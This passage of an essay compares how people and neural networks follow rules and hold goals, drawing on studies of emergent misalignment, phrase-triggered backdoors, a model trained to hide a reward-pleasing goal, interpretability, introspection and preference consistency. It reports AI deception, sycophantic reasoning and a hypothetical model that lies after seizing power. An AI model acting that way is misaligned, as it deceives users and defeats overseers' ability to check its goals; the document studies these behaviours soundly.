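> five digits: 0.98^5 ≈ 0.90
>
> 35 digits: 0.98^35 ≈ 0.49

Qwen3-32B scored 90% and 39%, which isn't much worse. Its decline is roughly what we would expect from an adder who makes occasional slips, so its score on long sums doesn't show that it lacks the rule. Its written steps are a better reason to doubt that it was following the rule it had been given. But occasional slips can't explain Qwen3-0.6B's results. That model got 76% of the sums right within its limit of 20 digits. At the same rate of slips, it should have got well over half right with one or two more digits, but it got none.

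Such a sudden collapse could still be a problem of performance. The ordinary versions of these models write their answers from left to right, so they have to give the first digit before writing down any of the carrying. People do long sums from right to left, with pencil and paper. For a fair comparison, people would have to call out the answer to a 21-digit addition from the left, without making notes, and many who can add would fail. The longer sums also put digits in positions that never appeared in the model's training sums. Barman and colleagues accept that their test doesn't fully separate difficulty reading long numbers from difficulty adding them.

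Alternatively, we could give the networks something that serves the purpose of paper, such as tools or room to reason at length. The researchers turned off the Qwen3 models' mode for reasoning at length before answering, and they note that tools might help models with longer sums. They also tested none of the strongest models of 2026, which might not fail in the same way.

People also learn addition differently from networks. A teacher shows a child how to carry and explains that the same step works in every column. The models in the main experiment got only questions and answers. To train people in a similar way, we could invent an operation, show them thousands of examples with short numbers, and test them on longer ones. But they would still draw on years of school arithmetic, just as the models draw on what they learned from earlier text.

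Someone who can add six-digit numbers on paper can probably add seven-digit numbers without another lesson. If a child were nearly always right with six digits and nearly always wrong with seven, we would look for an explanation in how the child was taught. This is a reason to think that people extend addition more reliably than small networks trained only on answers do.

### From insecure code to other bad behaviour

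Addition has one obvious continuation, but it is often less clear how someone should extend lessons about behavior, so we might expect more surprises there. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports a striking one.

Researchers trained GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave what they call misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice to the user and claims that AI should enslave humans.

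In one comparison, the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant gave the same kind of code, but a model trained on these examples hardly ever gave misaligned answers. So whether the bad behaviour spread depended partly on whether the assistant seemed to be deceiving the user.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. This model gave misaligned answers to other questions too, but almost only when the phrase was present. Someone who tested it without the phrase would have found little wrong with it. This makes it similar to a system that helps people until 2050, except that a phrase triggers the change in behavior instead of a date.

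In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI traced the effect partly to an internal feature associated with villainous or immoral characters. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

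The examples of insecure code fit at least two descriptions of the assistant's behavior. It may just be writing insecure code, or it may be acting maliciously more generally. The trained model sometimes continued as if the second description were right. People can easily understand this continuation, unlike quaddition. If a novelist introduced a programmer who secretly sabotaged his customers' work, we wouldn't be surprised if he were also cruel to his friends. The model may have learned this association from human writing, which has plenty of such characters.

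People might not change in the same way. Someone whose employer makes him sell faulty locks may become more dishonest in general, or he may hate the job and remain kind at home. Researchers couldn't ethically give people the training that Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, and they can't question separate copies of a person. But most people in such a job would at least not start saying occasionally that AI should enslave humans, as GPT-4o did, while giving sensible answers the rest of the time.

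### Predicting what comes next

When a hospital hires a nurse, her colleagues expect her to go on helping patients after her next birthday, and after 1 January 2050. They can't check this directly, but they know that she is a human being with an upbringing fairly similar to theirs, and that other nurses have passed many dates without starting to harm their patients. Because people resemble one another, what some have done is evidence of what others will do.

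We have less evidence of this kind about networks. They haven't been in use for long, and a new one may differ from its predecessors in its architecture as well as its training examples. In the experiments on addition, relabelling the digits raised one model's score on the longest sums from zero to about a third. In the experiments on code, the results depended heavily on the reason the user gave. A person who knows how other people extend a rule may not be able to guess how a particular network will.

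This difference could shrink as researchers learn more about networks, or as networks learn to extend rules more the way people do. In one respect, networks are already easier to predict than people, who get bored, change their minds and forget. Developers can set up a network to give the same answer every time it gets the same question.

The sceptic can accept all of this. Even if everyone who learns "add 2" writes 1002 after 1000, they might all mean a rule that departs from *add 2* at some number nobody will reach. The similarity in how people continue helps us predict their next answer and notice when someone's answer is unusual, but it doesn't supply the fact that would make an answer a mistake even if everyone gave it.

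## Are a person's motives easier to inspect than a network's?

If the nurse's colleagues began to doubt her, they could ask about her motives or watch her more closely, but they couldn't search her brain for a date. Researchers can do something like that with a network, so its motives may be easier to inspect than hers.

Better access could reduce underdetermination by ruling out hypotheses about a network's goal that fit its behaviour so far. It might not remove indeterminacy, and Kripke's sceptic would say that it can't.

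### What researchers can do to a network

Someone with a copy of a language model can read all its weights. She can give it the same input a thousand times, changing one word each time, without earlier attempts affecting later ones. She can also put thousands of copies into different situations, or change a single internal state while the model is running and see how the answer changes. Psychologists can do very little of this with people. A brain scan shows only rough patterns of activity, and nobody can return a person to the state they were in this morning.

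Researchers can read a network's weights without understanding them, though. Anthropic admits that it doesn't understand how its Claude models do most of what they do. One difficulty is that a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally and often matches something a person can recognise, such as Texas. They traced how some features in this substitute activate others, then checked the results by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

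For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found that features for Texas are active before the model answers, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the answer depends on an intermediate step about the state, although there was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers could sometimes find a plan before the model acted on it. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". Changing these features at that point changed how the line ended.

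Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe come from those successes. Even in these cases, they say, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### A model with a hidden goal

Marks and colleagues had trained another model to have a hidden goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues gave their model documents about a fictional study that listed things reward models wrongly prefer, such as recipes with chocolate. They trained it to exploit some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then began to exploit others on the list that nobody had trained it to exploit. For example, it ended its poems with a verse about the poem itself.

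The model might have learned a set of separate habits, or it might have a general aim of pleasing reward models. The extra verses suggest a general aim, and Lindsey and colleagues found more evidence inside the model. One feature was active mainly in text about the fictional study. It was also active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. When they suppressed this feature and several related ones, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

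When a user asked for the best soup ingredient, however, the model answered "chocolate" mostly because of features related to recipes in general. This looks more like a habit, although suppressing the features for reward models still changed the answer to "vegetables". So the model seems to have both the general aim and at least one habit. Asking the model would not have revealed this, because it had learned not to disclose it.

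Here access clearly reduced underdetermination, though it helped that the researchers knew which goal they were looking for. More than one description of the goal still fit the evidence. The model might aim to please reward models, or to do whatever the fictional study says they like. Telling the model that the study was wrong might distinguish these two goals. But no such test can distinguish the goal of pleasing reward models from the goal of pleasing them only until some date after the last test.

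### Many explanations of one small network

We might hope that this problem would disappear if researchers understood a network completely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this hope in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

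There is more than one way for the network to check whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether the first input is 1 and the second is not, or the second is 1 and the first is not. Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give every correct answer when the rest is gone. They found 85. For each circuit they asked which logical steps its units could be carrying out, given how active the units were, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations:

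> 85 × 535.8 ≈ 45,543

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two methods of computing "exclusive or" and looking for groups of units that matched the steps of each. A match counted as perfect only if changing the units affected the network exactly as changing the corresponding steps would affect the method. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first kind of search, and fewer than 2% did in the second.

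This looks like indeterminacy rather than missing evidence, because the researchers had every weight and could observe every unit. But the number of explanations depends on what counts as one. The first search tests whether a circuit *could* do the job alone, and several people in an office may be able to run the payroll when only one of them does. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any part out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since simplicity did not single one out in their experiments. Stricter standards would presumably reduce the number, but nobody has shown that they would reduce it to one.

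Language models might also differ from these tiny networks. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, and a language model learns a vast number. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

According to all 45,543 interpretations, the small network computes "exclusive or", but they differ on how. That may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, and Méloux and colleagues discuss this practical attitude as one possible response. It works well for "exclusive or", which has only four combinations of inputs. But two explanations of a language model might both fit every test and still predict different behaviour in 2050.

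Nobody can run a search like this on a human brain, so we don't know how many explanations would fit a brain. The result gives no reason to think that people's goals have a single correct description while networks' goals don't.

### Asking people for their reasons

We usually learn about people's motives by asking them, but their answers can be unreliable. In a 1967 experiment, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The researchers had faked the sound so that it sped up before electric shocks but not for pictures of snakes. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds and knew they weren't heartbeats. Yet their answers about how frightened they were of snakes showed no change.

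In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed this experiment and many like it. In another, people wrote essays against their own opinions and changed their minds as a result, but said they had already held the new opinion a week earlier. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When people explain their behaviour, they rely on general ideas about what is likely to cause what, so they are right only when the real cause is obvious.

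*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson distinguished knowing why we think or do something from knowing what we think or do. They allowed that a person knows more than observers do about her emotions, evaluations and plans. The nurse could therefore be wrong about why she wants to help people and still know that she wants to. The snake experiment doesn't fit this distinction well, because people in it seemed to be wrong about how frightened they were, although someone can go closer to a snake without becoming less afraid of it.

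Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment is open to other readings too. People chose between identical pairs of stockings, and a pair's position influenced their choice, but they said they chose on quality. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that one person might have made up a reason, while another might have chosen a pair that looked brighter to her because of its position. The second person would be right about why she chose the pair, even though it was no brighter than the others. A third might have thought she was supposed to justify her choice, and so never tried to say what caused it.

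*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people are often accurate about more ordinary choices. People made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, which differed in nine features such as size or plot. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers estimated the same weights from their choices. The correlation between a person's reports and these estimates, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Without the people who had considered only one feature, which is easy to report, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about the shortcuts they had used to reach a decision.

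Morris and colleagues think some earlier studies misjudged how much people know. Those studies assumed that everyone weighs all the features and adds the results, but only 40% of the people in the new studies seemed to choose this way.

People could give accurate answers without looking into their own minds, by noticing what they keep choosing and working out the reason, as anyone else could. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* describes this as a general problem for research on introspection. Morris and colleagues addressed it by showing each person's choices to someone else and paying these observers for accuracy. The observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, so people seem to know something about their reasons that others can't infer from their choices alone.

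Asking a person about her motives can therefore reduce underdetermination, even though we can't inspect them directly. It doesn't answer the sceptic, who will ask what her report means.

### Asking a model how it got 95

Lindsey and colleagues could compare a model's explanation with what happened inside it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. Inside the model, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another set represented the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5, and the two results together gave 95. When they asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

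This is the schoolbook method, which people describe many times in the text the model was trained on. The model learned from those descriptions how to explain sums, but it learned how to do them separately, as training adjusted its weights to give correct answers. Nisbett and Wilson similarly describe people as giving the explanation that sounds right. The comparison isn't exact, because someone who carries the 1 on paper can see herself doing it. But if we asked her how she knew that 6 and 9 make 15, she could probably say only that she remembered it.

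The model's false explanation doesn't show that it wasn't adding, since there are many ways to add. The internal evidence rules out the possibility that the model just has a trick for questions that look like sums. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model was predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

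Another false explanation looks more like a bad motive. The researchers asked the model for five times a cosine that it couldn't calculate, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, the value needed to reach 4. It had worked backwards from the user's answer while appearing to calculate forwards. When the researchers suppressed the features for the user's "4", the model's answer moved away from 0.8. People also reason towards the conclusion they want, but nobody can suppress the wish and see whether the reasoning changes.

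### Can a model report its own internal states?

To check whether a model's report of its own state is accurate, we need to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by putting a known state there himself. He recorded a model's internal activity when someone asked it about a word such as "ocean", and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

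Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected thought about 20% of the time, at the most effective strength and place in the network. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting something before it used the word, because otherwise it might have inferred the thought from its own answer. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never reported detecting anything. The injected patterns also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. Random patterns had to be stronger to have any effect, and even then it detected only 9 out of 100.

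The model failed much more often than it succeeded. After one injection it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." It did better when the question explained that someone might inject a thought. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two answers in 50 suggested that it had noticed the right thing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the model is told that half of the trials will have no injection. To pass, the model must name the right concept or a closely related one, so a lucky "yes" is not enough.

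One of Lindsey's experiments was about intention. He made it look as if the model had answered a question with the irrelevant word "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. It said that the word was an accident. But when he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. So it seems to consult its earlier internal states, and not just the text, when it says what it meant. It can also be wrong, since it had not chosen the word in either case. (The next section describes a similar trick that experimenters have played on people.)

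We can't compare the 20% with the correlation of 0.80 for people choosing homes, because the two tests measure different things. A language model could take the test about homes, which would allow a fairer comparison. Lindsey tested models from 2025 and earlier, and thinks the ability may grow as models improve. For now, a model's report of its motives is weak evidence by itself, but researchers can check it against the model's internal activity in a way that they can't check a person's report.

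### Internal facts need interpreting too

A sceptic can reply to all this evidence by asking what makes a pattern of activity that researchers call "Texas" stand for Texas, rather than for something that has merely gone along with Texas so far. Cappelen and Dever raise a similar question about networks that recognise animals. Researchers can find the image that most activates one part of such a network, and it may look like a dog's snout. But people are the ones who see the resemblance, and whether that part detects snouts has to depend on something about the network. In the same way, if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show you were thinking about Argentina.

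Cappelen and Dever allow that parts of a network can represent things, but they argue that finding a mechanism isn't enough to show this, and that failing to find one doesn't rule it out. They imagine a speaker who produces sentences by quick shortcuts, while a separate part of her brain contains the rules of grammar and occasionally corrects the shortcuts. If we looked only at what her brain was doing as she spoke, we would miss the rules she was following. A teacher could do the correcting instead, and then the rules would not be in her head at all. Similarly, a network's shortcuts for computing 36 + 59 might still count as adding if human arithmetic, through training, set the standard for them. The sceptic would then ask what makes human arithmetic addition.

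So internal evidence doesn't remove indeterminacy. It adds facts to the complete list of what a network is disposed to do, and that list didn't determine which outputs are mistakes. But internal evidence can rule out hypotheses that matter in practice. If suppressing the supposed snout detector stops the network from recognising dogs whatever the background, the detector wasn't simply responding to grass.

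Suppose a model gives harmful advice after 1 January 2050, and researchers find a feature in it that is active only when the text shows a date after that. If suppressing the feature stops the harmful advice, they have learned that the advice depends on the date and not, for example, on the user's tone. They may also have found a way to prevent it.

Access to a network's internals can sometimes even settle how it will behave in 2050. If an image classifier has fixed weights and receives only the image, the date can't affect its output. While its hardware works as designed, it will label the same picture in 2050 exactly as it does today. The nurse's colleagues can't have that kind of assurance about her. The sceptic can still say that the classifier's goal is to identify dogs until 2050 and something else afterwards, but the classifier would then fail, unnoticed, to act on its goal from 2050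 on.

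## How consistent are human and machine preferences when measured?

The nurse's wishes can also be unsettled in ways unrelated to 2050. If a patient asks whether he is dying, she may feel on Monday that she should tell him and on Friday that she should spare him. She wants to be both honest and kind, and may never have decided which matters more. Such vagueness, conflict and instability in what people want is ordinary indeterminacy, and it exists whether or not the sceptic is right. Researchers can measure some of it by asking for the same preference in more than one way and comparing the answers.

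### A swapped answer

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of two answers to the same question. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people online to pick the better answer in each of 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify their choice. People objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. One person picked an answer that used the planet Venus to explain the name "morning star". The rejected answer wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, but after the swap this person praised it as specific and accurate.

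Wu also tested fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. None of the fifteen was among the strongest models of late 2026. When a model picked Response B and gave its reasons, Wu replied "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

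People look much less consistent than models on these figures, but the models had an easier test. A model could reread both responses and its own reasons, while people had only the swapped answer and their memory. When Wu had the models first answer with a letter and no reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time instead of 1.5%. Three other models also did significantly worse, though six still caught nearly every false statement. The people may also have had only weak preferences to remember, since their choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs just 56.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

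In another test, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models tested without a coding error, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Wu didn't put the people under the same pressure, so we can't say whether they would have given in less often.

### Whom should the car hit?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) compared people and models on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should kill. They took the human answers from existing data and asked seven models about every pair of 50 characters, such as a male executive and an old woman. They then estimated how many different rankings of the characters were needed to explain the answers. Rankings that appear rarely count for less, so the estimate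 need not be a whole number.

| Who answered | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 |
| People | 2.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 |

People fall in the middle, but the table compares a crowd with individual models. The most common human ranking, which accounts for 59% of the comparisons, protects children and pregnant women. Another, which accounts for 26%, protects doctors and executives at their expense. Each person might hold one of these views quite consistently. When a single model needs several rankings, the inconsistency lies within that model. (The estimates for some models are also shaky. The method allowed at most five rankings, and it became less reliable with five when the researchers tried it on artificial data.)

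When it takes several rankings to account for a language model's answers to moral questions, this could reflect several values or confusion, and we can't tell which from the number of rankings alone. Chawla and colleagues compare a model to a parliament, because it learned from the writing of millions of people with incompatible values. But it also took several rankings to account for some models' answers about which of two American cities is larger. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third out of 50 in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one. These questions have correct answers, so the extra rankings reflect confusion, as Chawla and colleagues accept.

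### Prices from a social security number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports the best-known experiment on how consistent individuals are about prices. Fifty-five business students were shown six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. They had reason to answer carefully, because a random draw could commit them to a real purchase.

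The digits have nothing to do with what a keyboard is worth, but the fifth of the class with the highest digits would pay $55.64 for it on average, compared with $16.09 for the fifth with the lowest. Across the six products, students with digits above the median named prices between 57% and 107% higher than the others. A fifth of this class is only 11 people, so we shouldn't rely on the exact sizes of these gaps. But other researchers had already found that an initial number shifts what people will pay for public goods and how they value lotteries.

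More than 95% of the students priced the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues explain how arbitrary prices can be orderly. Suppose a student would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine, and her digits are 25. If she happens to say yes to $25, she has to value the better wine at more than that, and her later prices will fit with that choice. An economist who saw only these prices might conclude she had known all along what each bottle was worth to her.

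The students may have lacked information about the products, but a suggested price also affected people who knew exactly what they were pricing. In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant noise to 132 people, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need to hear it for various lengths of time. The 10-cent group asked for 39.82 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for 59.60 cents.

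### Arguing for the other side

Wu's experiment with swapped answers was based on one that Johansson, Hall and colleagues published in 2005. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, however, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. People missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had. Researchers call this choice blindness, and *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that it has been replicated in a variety of domains.

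People might care little about which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism. When people turned back to the first page to discuss their ratings, a hidden slip of paper had come away, leaving two of the statements reversed. Someone who had agreed that governments should not be allowed to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that they should.

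Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants corrected 44.4% of the reversed principles and 50.0% of the reversed issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. The reversals they missed moved their position by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale.

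### Can stable values produce unstable answers?

Hall and colleagues doubt that these people had stable values that the survey merely recorded poorly, because they defended the reversed positions so well. Independent raters, who didn't know which statements had changed, estimated each speaker's view from what they had said. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the reversed ratings.

But people who argue well for one side may still have stable values. A woman who cares about both privacy and safety has reasons for and against monitoring email. If she argues for it today and would have argued against it yesterday, perhaps she has never settled how much weight to give each. Her view on this issue is then indeterminate, though the values behind it may be stable. Or she may have a settled view but have trusted the page more than her memory, in which case her answer misrepresents her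 view.

People in the park were more likely to correct a reversed rating when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, as we would expect if they had firmer views on those questions. But they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. In Wu's experiment, some people who didn't report a swap gave reasons that fitted the answer they had first chosen, so they seem to have kept their original preference in some form.

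Some parts of a preference can also be more settled than others. Ariely's students had no definite price for a keyboard, but nearly all of them preferred it to a trackball. The nurse may likewise be willing to defend either a comforting lie or the painful truth, but never willing to defend leaving a patient in pain.

### Fitting numbers to a model's choices

If choices are consistent enough, we can summarise them with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted such functions to the choices of 23 language models, including GPT-4o. They described 500 outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and made it answer "A" or "B". They asked about a pair more than once, in both orders, and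 counted how often the model chose each outcome.

A model may give different answers to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as varying around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then:

> P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

The function Φ converts the gap between two averages, divided by their combined spread, into a probability. A result of 0 from that division gives 50%, 1 gives about 84%, and 2 gives about 98%. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that best match the model's choices.

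Suppose a model chooses the parrot over a goldfish 84% of the time, and a puppy over the parrot equally often. If all the spreads are the same, we can give the goldfish 0, the parrot 1 and the puppy 2 (in units of the combined spread), and predict that the puppy will beat the goldfish 98% of the time. If the goldfish usually beats the puppy instead, the preferences form a cycle, and no set of numbers can fit all three results.

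Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three outcomes. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of groups, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. The researchers concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They also estimated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

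### What does a good fit show?

A good fit shows that a few numbers can predict many choices, which would be impossible if the model chose at random. In one respect this is better evidence of a lasting order of preferences than the prices Ariely's students gave. The students could remember their first answer and keep later ones consistent with it, but the model could not, because Mazeika and colleagues sampled its answers independently.

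However, the numbers don't have to measure anything we would call a value. A program that always picked the outcome with the longer description would fit a utility function perfectly without caring about the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence against such trivial explanations. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities fairly well from the models' internal activity.

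A forced choice can also make a preference appear where there is none. Someone who thinks all lives matter equally still has to answer "A" or "B", and any slight habit in how she picks will look like a preference between nationalities. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate when they allowed indifference as an answer.

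### Changing the format of the question

Khan and colleagues also gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models from 2024 or early 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large). They varied only the order of the options, from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model answered with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between the 15 countries in the surveys.

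A model could seem to move from one country's opinions to another's just because the researchers reversed the order of the options. But Khan and colleagues didn't show the reversed questions to people. The figure of 0.114 measures how much countries differ. To compare people with models, we would need to know how much one person's answers change with the format.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compared people with models, using small rewordings that greatly changed what a question meant. The models, even CENTAUR, which was trained on data from psychological experiments, gave notably different answers from people.

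More recent models are also sensitive to the order of the options. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning turned off. The researchers asked each model which was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm and disloyalty. They used six sets of examples and presented each pair in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

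In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking of the seven wrongs. In only eight did the model favour the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least 90% every time. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking and six meeting the 90% threshold. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and examples. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm worst of the seven wrongs in one order and second least bad in the other.

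Wasson and colleagues regard this structure as weak, but it is much stronger than chance. There are 5,040 possible rankings of seven wrongs, and over two million ways to answer 21 questions with two options each:

> 7! / 2^21 = 5,040 / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.24%

Tossing a coin for each answer would produce a ranking in about one set in 400, whereas the models produced one in 60% of sets. This result is also closer to that of Mazeika and colleagues than it seems. Seven wrongs form 35 groups of three, so even if only 1% of these groups were cycles, up to 35% of the sets could contain one.

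### Can averaging create an order?

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, as researchers often do. Four of the five models now fitted a single ranking, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. For three of these models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Anyone who saw only the averages would have thought the models shared a stable moral outlook. Part of the agreement may come from the examples, since people had rated the physical harm examples as more serious than the disloyalty ones in all six sets.

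Averaging can also make several rankings look like one, and Chawla and colleagues argue that no single ranking with random variation explains their models' choices. Their test was stricter than looking for cycles. If a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain. But the rule holds only if the random variation is similar for every outcome, and Mazeika and colleagues allowed it to differ. If y almost always beats z, and x ranks above both on average but varies a lot, x may beat z only 84% of the time. This breaks the rule even though the three outcomes have one ranking. The test therefore doesn't rule out the kind of utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. However, Chawla and colleagues also found that several rankings often predicted new choices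 better than one.

Wasson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's moral choices did fit rankings, but they didn't test people themselves. They note that the order of questions affects human moral judgements too, and that nobody has settled whether it affects models more. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, a 2026 audit, found that models' preferences depend on how researchers ask the question. It also lacks a human comparison, and proposes giving people the same questions.

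Such an experiment would be harder to run on people, who remember what they said the first time. Someone may repeat her first answer because she still agrees with it or because she wants to seem consistent. Models can have a similar bias when their earlier answers are visible. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it was presented as the model's own, but not when it was presented as another model's. The researchers could remove this influence by hiding the answer, but they couldn't make a person forget hers.

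## If people are in the same position, is the worry about AI weaker?

Patients trust the nurse, although everything she has done also fits the goal "help people until 2050". If networks are in no worse a position than she is, perhaps we should worry less about them too. Whether this tu quoque reply works depends on why people were worried, and some have based their worry on the sceptical arguments themselves.

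### The truth until a certain date

Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an article for Scientific American, compares two functions that a language model might learn. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie to achieve its goals. Everything the model does before that date fits both, so Arvan concludes that no research can show which it has learned until it is too late. (The date has passed without an AI system gaining power over humanity, but he could simply pick a later one.)

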